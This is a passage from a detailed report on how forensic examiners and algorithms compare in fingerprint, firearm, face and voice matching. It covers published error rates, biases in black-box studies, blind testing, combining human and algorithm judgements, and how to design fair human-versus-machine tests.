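| Origin of the latent prints | Number of prints | True source not ranked first | Missed at the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved FBI cases | 516 | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| US Department of Defense | 5,257 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| FBI Laboratory | 49 | 10.2% | too few prints |
| Fingerprint-capture competition | 2,272 | 25.1% | 31.7% |

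The same program missed 15 times as many prints in one set as in another. Part of the reason is probably how prints got into each set. FBI examiners had confirmed the source of every print from the solved cases, so that set could not include a print that nobody had matched. The competition prints came from known participants, so their source was certain even when the print was poor. Still, NIST's *New ELFT Dataset* (2026), the notice announcing the competition set, reports that certified examiners had judged its prints good enough for identification.

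In a one-page summary of the same program, NIST (2026) gives a success rate of 99.3%, the highest of 22 programs. That figure covers 285 of the 516 FBI prints. NIST also gives a rate of 75% for the program, so a salesman and a defence lawyer could both quote NIST correctly while giving very different success rates.

A success rate based on rank also doesn't measure how strong the match is, so NIST warns that laboratories may waste time checking weak candidates. *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST* (Fiumara, 2025) reports that Beijing Hisign Technology's latest program ranked the true source first for 95.1% of Department of Defense prints, up from 92.6% for its first program. But the latest program was much worse at separating the true source from strangers by score, and its miss rate at the 1% threshold was 52.7%, up from 17.9%.

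Most companies improved on both measures. At the 1% threshold, Innovatrics's first program missed 25.8% of the Department of Defense prints, but its later programs missed 8.0% by April 2025 and 4.9% by July 2026. An algorithm's error rate can therefore be out of date within a year or so.

Error rates from small test sets can also be misleading. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) shows that, on the 49 FBI Laboratory prints, a program from the French company Idemia failed to rank the true source first for 6.1% and one from Innovatrics for 10.2%, a difference of two prints.

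### Why the two sets of rates cannot be subtracted

Suppose a court asks whether examiners or software miss more fingerprints. In the 2022 test, examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of same-source pairs. They failed to identify 37.4%, if inconclusive answers and unusable prints count as misses too. The Innovatrics program missed 4.9% of the Department of Defense prints and 31.7% of the competition prints. Subtracting one figure from the other gives four answers:

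| Examiners' rate | Software's rate | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% wrongly excluded | 4.9% (Department of Defense) | examiners, by 0.7 points |
| 4.2% wrongly excluded | 31.7% (competition) | examiners, by 27.5 points |
| 37.4% not identified | 4.9% (Department of Defense) | software, by 32.5 points |
| 37.4% not identified | 31.7% (competition) | software, by 5.7 points |

The figures are correct, but the differences between them don't show whether the examiners or the program were more accurate. The two worked on different prints. Examiners could decline to answer, while the program had to rank candidates for every print. The program's miss rate also depends on the threshold NIST chose. Allowing false alarms in 10% of searches instead of 1% would lower the miss rate on the competition prints from 31.7% to 28.7%.

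The tasks also differ, which makes false matches even harder to compare than misses. An examiner compares two prints, while the program has to find one person among 1.6 million. The program's false alarm rate of 1% is five times the examiners' 0.2%, but it applies to a whole search, so it amounts to one false alarm for every 160 million people searched. At the examiners' rate of 0.2% per comparison, a single search of 1.6 million people would produce 3,200 false matches.

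No examiner would do that, because most of those prints look nothing alike. The 0.2% applies to look-alikes that a search program had already picked out, so the examiners' rate depends partly on how good the software was at finding prints they could mistake for a match.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Statisticians doubt that the error rates measured for examiners apply to examiners in general. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that every such study they know of used volunteers, who they suspect make fewer errors than other examiners. To see which examiners the studies might leave out, they looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database. Only 38% were both AFTE members and employed by a public body, which they quote as entry rules for the FBI/Ames study.

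Monson and colleagues say that volunteers did not have to belong to AFTE, and 18 of the 157 who answered a question about accreditation worked in laboratories without it. The sample was probably broader than the criticism suggests, but examiners still chose whether to take part. Of the 256 who expressed interest, 173 took part, and the researchers accept that they could not control who dropped out.

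Ulery and colleagues had already explained that they did not draw a random sample because nobody has a list of all US fingerprint examiners. Some participants had not volunteered but took part because their employers encouraged or required them to. The researchers also accept that averages are of limited value when examiners and casework vary so much.

Many examiners also leave tests unfinished. In Eldridge and colleagues' study of palm prints, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a decision on any different-source pair. Those 185 decided on 2,560 of the 4,070 different-source pairs they received, so 37% of their decisions were missing.

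Missing answers bias the error rate only if they would have been worse than the rest. Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in the palm-print data. Participants who worked outside the United States were only 18% of the group but made half of the false identifications. They also made up 19% of the examiners analysed but 29% of those who skipped more than half of the items, a gap that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups with higher error rates did not, so the evidence is only suggestive.

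Researchers who run the studies usually say that examiners leave some pairs unanswered because they are busy. Khan and Carriquiry reply that busy examiners may do the easy pairs first, which would make the group look more accurate than it is. To and Cuellar report that examiners in the 2022 fingerprint test could not skip or reorder pairs, so they could not have done the easy ones first. They could still give up when the test became too hard.

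How much the missing answers matter depends on what one assumes about them. Khan and Carriquiry (2023) used statistical models to estimate the missing answers and concluded that a published error rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4%, or more than 28% if inconclusive answers also count as missing. The models had no information about the skipped items or the examiners who skipped them, and Khan and Carriquiry say that their models do not solve the problem.

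Khan and Carriquiry estimate that about 35% of the answers in the FBI/Ames study are missing. Their estimate treats all six packets of test items as compulsory, but Chumbley and colleagues say they asked examiners to complete as many as their workload allowed. Nearly all the missing answers come from whole packets that examiners didn't return, and few come from difficult pairs that they skipped.

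If examiners had made false identifications on 5% of the missing different-source bullets, seven times the published rate, the overall rate would be about 2.2% instead of 0.7%. The overall rate would reach 8.4% only if they had made false identifications on about 23% of the missing sets, roughly the rate of the worst participant in the study. A true rate two or three times the published one is plausible, but a rate twelve times as high would require extreme assumptions.

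### Unrepresentative guns

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of firearms examiners and concluded that none can show that the method is valid. They criticize the studies for using volunteers, for missing answers, for how they scored inconclusives, and for not calculating in advance how many guns and examiners they needed. They also object to the published margins of error, because many answers in a study involve the same gun, and a gun that leaves confusing marks can produce a cluster of errors. The FBI/Ames model allows for differences between examiners but not between guns, and Monson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its results approximate.

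A study's guns should also resemble those used in crimes. Cuellar and colleagues say researchers need to establish which guns and ammunition criminals use, then sample from them. Monson and colleagues reply that their test was harder than most casework, so its error rates may be an upper limit for real cases.

That is true of the guns and ammunition, which they chose for their confusing marks, but not of the bullets' condition. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues say that no earlier study had tested examiners on damaged bullets, which are common at crime scenes. A test can be harder than casework in one way and easier in another, so nobody can yet say whether 0.66% is too high or too low for real cases.

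### Tests hidden in casework

A blind test avoids some of these problems, because everyone in the laboratory takes it and treats it as ordinary work. Monson and colleagues considered one for the FBI/Ames study but rejected it because the law required participants' consent, the researchers could not have kept participants anonymous, and test bullets might have got mixed up with real evidence. Ulery and colleagues thought blind tests might work where laboratories handle evidence electronically, but could be too complicated for physical items.

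The Houston Forensic Science Center, which began blind testing in 2015, showed that a single laboratory can run blind tests in firearms examination. According to Undark, examiners there know that some of their cases may be tests. Anyone who spots one gets a gift card, and anyone who mistakes a real case for a test pays the director a dollar.

Examiners sometimes guessed correctly that a sample was a test, so the laboratory could compare their answers on tests they had recognised with those on tests they had not. In a 2025 paper with Peter Stout and several others from the laboratory, Nicholas Scurich reported that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew that the sample was a test. He and his co-authors also compared the share of inconclusive results in casework, which examiners estimated at about 20%, with the share in formal studies, which has exceeded 50%.

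If examiners are more cautious in tests, the published error rates may be too low for casework. Suppose they make 0.7 false identifications per 100 different-source comparisons in a test. In casework, they also reach a decision on 30 in every 100 comparisons that they would have called inconclusive in the test. If one in twenty of those extra decisions were a false identification, the total would rise to 2.2 per 100.

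The Houston result comes from a small and uneven comparison. Only three of the 11 examiners spotted any test samples, and a sample that looks odd enough to be recognised may also be harder to compare. Stout calls the data unique but notes that he set up the programme for quality control and that its results may not apply to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country. The gap between 20% and 50% is also hard to interpret, because researchers often choose difficult material on purpose for formal studies.

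Other specialists object more strongly. Max Guyll, who led the cartridge-case study described earlier, wrote that several problems prevent firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that one laboratory's tests cannot be compared with national studies. The journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror, by contrast, thinks the data refute all black-box studies done so far. Both reactions go further than data from 11 examiners can justify. The data do support more blind testing, in laboratories that randomly decide which examiners to warn.

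Blind tests can also measure parts of the process that other tests leave out. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that a fingerprint search listed the true source among its top ten candidates for only 41.7% of test prints, compared with the 53.4% expected from the prints' quality. An examiner cannot identify someone the search did not list. The examiners' error rates in the 2011 and 2022 studies do not include such failures, because the researchers supplied both prints.

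### Known mistakes in real cases

An audit of casework in which other examiners look again would catch most false identifications but miss some false exclusions. In the 2022 fingerprint test, no second examiner repeated a false identification, but 15% of the false exclusions happened more than once.

The majority can also be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite 45 occasions in the palm-print study when an examiner identified a pair that most others had excluded. The examiner in the minority was right on 36 of them. An audit that treated the majority's conclusion as correct would have recorded those 36 identifications as errors.

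DNA is a better way to check examiners' conclusions, and in the FBI's review of hair comparisons it showed that 11% of the matches were wrong. That figure is still not the kind of error rate that black-box studies measure, because calculating one would also require the number of different-source hairs that examiners correctly excluded.

Wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches are even less useful for estimating error rates. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked his picture out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Reporters and lawyers have since documented several similar arrests in the United States.

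If ten wrongful arrests after face searches are known, they make up 1% of such arrests if police made 1,000 over the same period, but only 0.01% if police made 100,000. US police forces publish no national count of arrests after face searches, so either figure could be closer to the truth. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, because one comes to light only if the suspect has a good alibi, a persistent lawyer or some luck. When a search fails to list the real culprit, there is usually no arrest, so nobody has a reason to complain.

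Known cases also seldom show whether the software or the people were less accurate, because both contributed to the mistake. The software proposed Williams, but the police chose to arrest him. The FBI's fingerprint search listed Brandon Mayfield among its candidates, an examiner identified him as the source of the print, and colleagues who knew of that conclusion confirmed it. Such cases are more useful for finding weak points in a procedure than for calculating how often it fails. In Mayfield's case the weak point was the checking, since Ulery and colleagues' results suggest that an examiner who did not know the first conclusion would probably have disagreed with it.

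## Examiners working with algorithms

Many police forces and laboratories use software to propose candidates and people to judge them, as in the Williams and Mayfield cases. The accuracy of the person and algorithm together therefore often matters more than which is more accurate alone.

An examiner and an algorithm can be combined in two main ways. In fusion, they judge the pair independently, and their judgements are then merged, usually by averaging. In advice, the examiner sees the algorithm's answer before deciding. Averaging an examiner's judgement with a good algorithm's has often been more accurate than either alone. People who receive a good algorithm's advice have usually been less accurate than the algorithm alone.

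### How averaging works

An examiner's ratings might run from −3 to +3 and an algorithm's scores from 0.20 to 0.80, so somebody has to put them on the same scale before averaging them. Phillips and colleagues stretch the scores to fit the ratings:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating.

A score of 0.62 becomes (0.42 ÷ 0.60) × 6 − 3 = 1.2. If the examiner rated the same pair −1, the average is 0.1. The researchers do this for every pair in the test and calculate the AUC from the averages.

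An invented example shows why averaging can help:

| Pair | True state | Examiner | Algorithm, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same person | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| B | same person | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| C | different people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The examiner wrongly ranks B below C, and the algorithm wrongly ranks A below C, so each has an AUC of 0.5. The averages rank both same-person pairs above C, for an AUC of 1. Averaging works here only because the examiner and the algorithm made mistakes on different pairs. If both had rated B at −1, the average would also have ranked B below C.

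A simple average also gives more influence to scores that spread over more of the scale. The formula always stretches the algorithm's scores to both ends, while forensic professionals tend to avoid the ends, so a cautious examiner affects the result less than the algorithm does. The formula also needs the lowest and highest scores from a set of pairs, which a single case doesn't have, so a laboratory would have to take those two scores from reference pairs.

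### One examiner and one algorithm

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* tested this kind of averaging on its 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers averaged each of the 57 facial examiners with each of the four algorithms and compared the results with those of all 1,596 possible pairs of examiners.

| Added to one examiner | Algorithm's AUC alone | Result |
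|---|---|---|
| A2015 | 0.68 | no better than the examiner alone |
| A2016 | 0.76 | about as good as two examiners |
| A2017a | 0.85 | about as good as two examiners |
| A2017b | 0.96 | median AUC of 1.0, better than two examiners |
| A2017b and A2017a | 0.96 and 0.85 | no better than adding A2017b alone |

A2016 gave the most surprising result. On its own it did no better than the median fingerprint examiner, but it helped a facial examiner as much as a second facial examiner did. The researchers' explanation is that fusion works best when the two judgments are reached in different ways, and that people and algorithms differ more in this respect than two examiners do.

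People also reached a median of 1.0 without an algorithm, but only by averaging the judgments of four examiners or three super-recognisers. The average of ten students had a median of only 0.88, below that of a single examiner. Averaging also made confident mistakes rarer. Two specialists together made fewer than a single specialist, and one specialist combined with A2017b made fewer still.

The median of 1.0 is only a small improvement, because A2017b alone had already ranked 92 of the 96 comparisons correctly, so the examiners could correct at most four. At least half of the 57 combinations ranked all four correctly, which is evidence that the examiners used information that the algorithm did not.

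### When averaging helps

Adding a person to an algorithm helped in the 2018 study, but Phillips and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit depends on how close the two are in accuracy. They call this the proximal accuracy rule. Earlier research had found the same for pairs of people. In a study of more than 20,000 diagnoses by 140 doctors, averaging two doctors' judgements was more accurate than the better doctor alone only when both were about equally accurate.

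The researchers reused the 84-pair face test, with its 73 participants and an older neural network, and the 20-pair test, with its 184 participants and A2017b. For each combination they calculated

fusion benefit = AUC of the averaged judgements − AUC of the better partner.

The benefit shrank as the gap between the partners grew. On the 84-pair test, the correlation between gap and benefit was −0.90 for people paired with the network and −0.74 for people paired with each other. Luck explains part of this, because a partner who scores well by chance both widens the gap and lowers the benefit. But the pattern is too strong for luck to be the main cause, and it appeared in both tests.

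To find the break-even gap, beyond which averaging a person's ratings with the algorithm's no longer helps, the researchers tried a range of limits. If a person's AUC was within the limit of the algorithm's, they averaged the two sets of ratings. Otherwise, they used the algorithm's ratings alone. The limit that gave the highest average AUC was 0.092 on the 84-pair test and 0.188 on the harder 20-pair test. Adding the ratings of a person scoring 0.855 could therefore still improve on a network scoring 0.947, and on the harder test, adding those of a person scoring 0.770 could improve on A2017b.

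| Average AUC | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the limit averaged, algorithm alone for the rest | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People paired with each other at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| People paired with each other in the best possible way | 0.973 | 0.961 |

On the first test, averaging each participant's judgments with the algorithm's raised the average score, but 18 of the 73 pairings (about 25%) did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874. On the 20-pair test, where participants varied more in ability, averaging each participant's judgments with A2017b's gave a lower average score than A2017b alone.

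The gains from the rule are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers chose each limit using the same people and pairs they used to show the gain, so some limit was bound to look good. The best check would be to set the limit on one group and test it on different people and faces. The two limits also differ by a factor of two, so a laboratory cannot simply adopt either. To apply the rule, it would need to know each examiner's accuracy beforehand, and a 20-pair test gives only a rough estimate, with a standard error about half the size of the smaller limit.

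The network in the 84-pair test dates from 2015. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reported that a newer network classified all 168 pairs in the fuller version of that test correctly. Two commercial systems later scored 1.0 on the 20 pairs. Averaging a person's judgments with those of a system that scores perfectly can't improve the result and may make it worse. To show that examiners still add something, a test would need harder images, such as poor surveillance footage, on which the best algorithms make mistakes.

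### When people see the algorithm's answer

Showing people the computer's answer as advice is closer to how border guards and police use face recognition. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five experiments with members of the British public. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer, "same" or "different", shown on the screen. The researchers told participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

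Because the real network made no mistakes on these faces, the researchers simulated some. In most experiments they reversed its answer on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail. In the last experiment they chose pairs that people found either very easy or very hard.

| Computer's advice | Computer alone | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
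| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate, but people not told how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Good advice helped people in every experiment, but no group did as well as the computer alone. The main cause was under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. In the first row, people got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The computer got only two wrong, so people must have overridden it on about 12 pairs where it was right, even though the researchers had told them it was 97.6% accurate.

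The same people also showed over-reliance, meaning they accepted wrong advice. In the first experiment, when the computer wrongly labelled two different people as the same, accuracy on those pairs dropped by about 15 percentage points, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were few such pairs. The last experiment gave people the best chance to be useful, because the computer failed only on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly by themselves. Accuracy on those pairs still fell, and the group scored about eight points below the computer, although Carragher and Hancock had predicted that people would catch these mistakes and beat it.

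However, people did not follow the computer blindly. When only 54.8% of its answers were right, their accuracy hardly changed, whether or not the researchers had told them how inaccurate the computer was.

A very accurate algorithm is hard for a person to improve on, because overriding even a few of its correct answers can cancel the benefit of correcting its mistakes. If the algorithm is right on 95% of pairs and a person corrects half of its mistakes, the person adds 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Overriding about 2.6% of the algorithm's correct answers would cancel that gain. If the algorithm is right on 99% of pairs and the person still corrects half of its mistakes, overriding about 0.5% of its correct answers would cancel the gain.

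Experiments that invent the algorithm's mistakes and use equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs differ from a passport desk, where few travellers use someone else's document. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which only 10% of the 160 pairs showed different people. The faces reflected London's ethnic mix, and the advice was the unaltered output of an algorithm that got every pair right. None of the participants, who all lived in London, did as well as the algorithm.

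Showing people the similarity score along with the algorithm's answer did not make them more accurate. People who saw only the answer, "same" or "different", leaned more towards "same" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Because this algorithm was never wrong, the experiments cannot show whether people would catch a real mistake.

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues re-analysed the five earlier experiments, comparing people's performance with statistical models of how two partners might combine their information. According to Mueller and colleagues, the results fitted some of the least efficient models. They also cite later work in which some participants reached a perfect score with an algorithm's help, so the average doesn't show that some people use advice well.

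### Listeners who saw the likelihood ratio

The same thing happened with voices. Basu and colleagues gave 57 new North American listeners the 61 poor-quality pairs from their first experiment, along with the voice system's likelihood ratio for each pair. The instructions explained likelihood ratios and showed how the system had performed on more than 88,000 other pairs.

The listeners did much better than the earlier group, who had only listened. None of them had a lower Cllr than the system's 0.42, though the best listener scored 0.43. The best results came from people who stayed close to the system's numbers. By number of errors, one listener beat the system by a single pair and another tied with it.

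Anyone who had copied the system's numbers exactly would have scored 0.42, but nobody did. For these listeners, therefore, listening did not measurably improve Cllr and usually made it worse. Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely only on a validated system, without adding their own listening. They note that research in other fields has found the same order, with the algorithm alone doing best, people who can adjust its answer next, and unaided people last.

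### What a head-to-head result predicts

Testing an examiner against an algorithm is a useful first guide to whether averaging their judgments will help, because it measures the gap between them. The 2018 results fit the later rule. A2015 scored 0.25 below the median examiner and added nothing, while A2016 scored 0.17 below and was as useful as a second examiner. So the less accurate of the two can still help if the gap is small.

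Test scores alone do not show whether an examiner and an algorithm make the same mistakes. Two algorithms with equal AUCs could help an examiner by very different amounts if only one fails on the pairs the examiner finds hard. Carragher and Hancock found that their network and people partly agreed about which pairs were difficult, with a correlation of 0.56 between people's accuracy and the network's similarity score on same-person pairs. Testers can measure this overlap if they publish each side's answer to every pair, not just the overall scores.

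Head-to-head results are a much poorer guide to what happens when people receive advice. In the experiments above, people reached 83.5% accuracy with advice from a computer that was 97.6% accurate, and about 83% with advice from one that was 90.5% accurate. How far people trusted the computer on each pair mattered more than how accurate it was, and tests of people and computers separately don't measure that trust.

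These results come from members of the public, and forensic examiners may behave differently. Carragher and Hancock's participants spent an average of 18 minutes on 168 pairs, while examiners may spend days on one. But professional experience alone does not solve the problem. In an earlier study that Carragher and Hancock describe, software searched a large database and listed the eight faces most similar to a photograph. Passport officers who used such software every day made mistakes on more than half of the lists, about the same as students, although trained facial examiners did better.

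The difference between fusion and advice is also less firmly established than the results suggest. The averaging studies included trained examiners and measured AUC, while the advice experiments tested untrained people, mostly on yes-or-no answers. None of them gave the same people the same faces under both arrangements. It still makes practical sense to record examiners' judgements before they see the algorithm's answer. An examiner who has already seen the score may simply repeat it, and a court that hears both could mistake one piece of evidence for two. Carragher and Hancock suggest weighting the two independent judgements by each side's past accuracy in similar conditions, while letting the person flag an obvious mistake by the algorithm.

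## How to design a fair comparison

Changing the test conditions can change the result of a comparison between people and an algorithm, even when the task stays the same. Two studies of crime prediction, a field close to forensic comparison, show how large the effect can be. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared members of the public with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Each of 400 online participants read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

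In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with almost the same result and then varied the conditions. Some participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, as in the original study, and others did not. Some predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again for any crime, which happened to 48% of the defendants, and others predicted whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime, which happened to 11%.

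| Share of defendants rearrested | Feedback after each prediction | People | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | yes | 64% | 65% |
| 48% | no | 62% | 65% |
| 11% | yes | 83% | 89% |
| 11% | no | 60% | 89% |

The gap was 1 point in the first row and 29 points in the last, although both rows used the same program and the same 1,000 defendants. Every comparison involves testers' choices that can affect the gap like this, and the way to correct for them depends on the choice.

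### Selecting the cases

When one side helps to choose the cases, the choice can decide the result, as with the face pairs that older algorithms screened for the 2018 study. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an example from object recognition. Researchers cropped photographs down to the smallest patch that people could still recognise, such as an aeroplane's cockpit and wheel. When they made the patch slightly smaller, people's accuracy collapsed, while the accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. The researchers concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways, but they had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team started with the smallest patches that a network could recognise, the network's accuracy collapsed just as suddenly as the patches shrank.

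The difficulty of the test pairs also affects the comparison. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, gave 24 difficult pairs of fingerprints to each of 44 qualified examiners and 44 novices, and used the answers to simulate other versions of the test. As the simulated pairs became easier, both groups approached a perfect score and the examiners' advantage disappeared. In another simulation, novices took two tests without improving in between. If just three of the 24 pairs in the second test were easy, the results showed a statistically significant improvement more than half the time. Similarly, examiners and an algorithm could seem to differ in accuracy only because they received different sets of pairs.

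The safest approach is to give examiners and algorithms the same pairs, drawn at random from a large pool that resembles casework. Robson and colleagues drew a different random set of 24 pairs for each examiner from a pool of 48, and gave the same 24 to a matched novice, so the result did not depend on one set. If testers need hard pairs, they can choose them by a measure that doesn't depend on either side's answers, such as the number of pixels between the eyes in a face image or the damage to a bullet. They can then check the difficulty in a pilot test with people and algorithms that won't be in the real one.

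### Information, tools and time

Dressel and Farid's participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, though they saw only a few facts about each defendant, such as age, sex, current charge and past offences. *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dartmouth's announcement of the study, reports that COMPAS uses more than a hundred items of information, but that age and the number of past convictions are enough to match its accuracy.

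To test what happens when more information is useful, Lin and colleagues used records from a different risk-assessment tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants read short descriptions of defendants, and others read longer ones covering matters such as employment and drug use. The longer descriptions barely helped people, but they improved the rankings of the statistical models that the researchers had fitted. In one set of records, when people with the longer descriptions ranked defendants by risk, the top half included 58% of those who went on to reoffend. Picking half at random would find 50%. The LSI-R found 74%, and the researchers' own model found 80%.

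Even the longer descriptions were simpler than a real file, because they contained only facts that help to predict reoffending. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out that a judge also has to deal with a lot of irrelevant and sometimes prejudicial material. Several of them have spent their careers developing and studying risk-assessment tools, though none has ties to COMPAS. Their point also applies to forensic laboratories, because a participant who sees two neatly cropped fingerprints does not first have to find the useful part of a smudged surface.

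Time limits affect people more than software. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can run any number of trials without getting tired. Testers often shorten the task to avoid tiring people, as Basu and colleagues did with their voice clips, but this can remove data the algorithm could use. Robson and colleagues warn that their examiners' 83% accuracy does not represent their accuracy in casework, because the examiners worked under time limits and without their usual tools.

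Firestone argues that the conditions in a fair comparison can be equal without being identical. The argument relies on a distinction in psychology between competence, what someone knows or can do, and performance, what they actually do in a test. Babies drop their toys as though they did not know that things fall. Yet they stare longer at objects that appear to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they do know and that poor control of their hands hides the knowledge. Similarly, an experiment on how rewards affect learning would use water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults, because paying all three in dollars would not motivate the rats and would make the comparison useless.

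Machines face restrictions too. Some neural networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels, which may help explain seemingly bizarre mistakes, such as confidently labeling certain patterns of meaningless shapes "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from similar lists, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

Firestone wants to know whether people and machines share the same underlying abilities, whereas a forensic laboratory wants to know how well each will do the job. The laboratory should therefore remove obstacles that exist only in the test but keep those found in casework, such as blur and bad camera angles, for both. An examiner who normally has a day and image-enhancement software should have both in the test, and an algorithm that normally receives the original video file should not have to work from a screenshot.

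Readers need to know the test conditions to judge whether a comparison was fair, but testers seldom describe them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI systems that interpret images. Of these, 49 included human results, but only one gave the time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

### Prevalence and feedback

Forensic tests often contain equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, while casework may not. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) had 224 people compare 100 pairs of fingerprints each. About half were forensic science trainees and the rest were novices. Some participants saw a set in which half of the pairs came from the same finger, and others saw a set in which 90% did. All participants learned after each answer whether it was correct.

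| Same-source pairs in the test | False identifications | False exclusions | All answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 29% | 37% |
| 90% | 70% | 13% | 19% |

When matches were common, participants were no better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they were more willing to say "match". Their overall error rate halved while their false identification rate rose by more than half. Trainees were as susceptible as novices. Growns and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same effect in baggage screeners and doctors, but their own experiment included no working examiners.

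An algorithm with a fixed threshold does not adapt in this way. Suppose it had the same error rates as people in the balanced test, falsely identifying 45% of different-source pairs and missing 29% of same-source pairs. If 90% of the pairs were same-source, about 31% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 19% for people. People would appear far more accurate, although they would falsely identify 70% of different-source pairs and the algorithm 45%.

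Identity document checks probably show the effect in the other direction, because fake documents are rare. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking faces against identity documents, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when that kind made up 20% of the test. The researchers guess that fewer than 1% of real travellers use a fake document, so they think their experiment understates the problem.

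Participants learn from feedback how common each answer is. In the reoffending study, Lin and colleagues told everyone that 11% of the defendants would be rearrested for violence, but people who received no feedback still predicted far too many arrests. Feedback raised their accuracy from 60% to 83%. Because of such feedback, Holsinger and colleagues regard the original experiment as training, not a test of untrained judgement. In practice, judges rarely learn what became of the people they sentenced, and fingerprint examiners rarely learn about their false exclusions.

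Overall accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. A rule that always predicted no violent rearrest would have been right 89% of the time, the same as COMPAS. Testers should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately. They should give no feedback during the test unless the job provides it. Robson and colleagues recommend roughly equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs. That is sensible for measuring ability, provided the numbers vary somewhat between participants so that they can't guess by elimination. If the claim concerns a place where one kind of pair is rare, such as a passport desk, a separate group should take the test with that mix.

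### Experts, novices and teams

A study that finds an algorithm more accurate than "humans" may have compared it with students rather than forensic examiners. In the fingerprint test by Robson and colleagues, examiners gave the right answer 83% of the time and novices 59%. An algorithm that scored 70% on the same pairs would be more accurate than the novices but less accurate than the examiners. The two groups differed more on different-source pairs, where examiners were right 88% of the time and novices 48%, than on same-source pairs, where examiners were right 77% of the time and novices 70%.

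The definition of an expert can change even within a study. Growns and colleagues planned to count as trainees only students who wanted to become fingerprint examiners. Only 53 of their 116 trainees met this condition, so the researchers included anyone with some education in forensic science. Half of the group had no fingerprint training. The researchers had published the original definition in advance and reported results under both definitions, so readers can see that the change did not affect the findings.

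Dressel and Farid assumed, without asking, that their online participants knew little about criminal justice. Holsinger and colleagues note that the task was titled "Predicting Crime", which may have attracted people interested in the subject, and that participants earned an extra five dollars if more than 65% of their answers were right. Testers can avoid such doubts by deciding beforehand which qualifications count, asking every participant about them, and including some novices. If the novices do as well as the examiners, the test was probably too easy to measure expertise.

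Pooling people's answers can reverse the result of a comparison. Dressel and Farid collected about 20 predictions for each defendant. Individually, participants were right 62% of the time, 3 points less than COMPAS. The majority answer for each defendant was right 67% of the time, about 2 points more than COMPAS. That lead amounts to about 18 defendants in 1,000 and could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues point out that Dressel and Farid also calculated the AUC from pooled answers, so it describes a crowd rather than a typical person.

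An algorithm should be compared with a single expert if one examiner does the work in practice, and with a team if a second examiner always checks the first. The team should follow the laboratory's procedure, since laboratories don't verify results by averaging 20 independent opinions. If the test combines several experts' opinions, the testers should also report how well several algorithms do when their scores are averaged.

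### Thresholds and the right to abstain

Letting participants abstain can leave a test without a clear winner, as in an experiment by Bird and colleagues that Robson and colleagues describe. Professional handwriting examiners and novices tried to tell genuine from disguised handwriting, and both groups could answer "inconclusive".

| Group | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 73% | 23% | 4% |
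| Novices | 80% | 8% | 12% |

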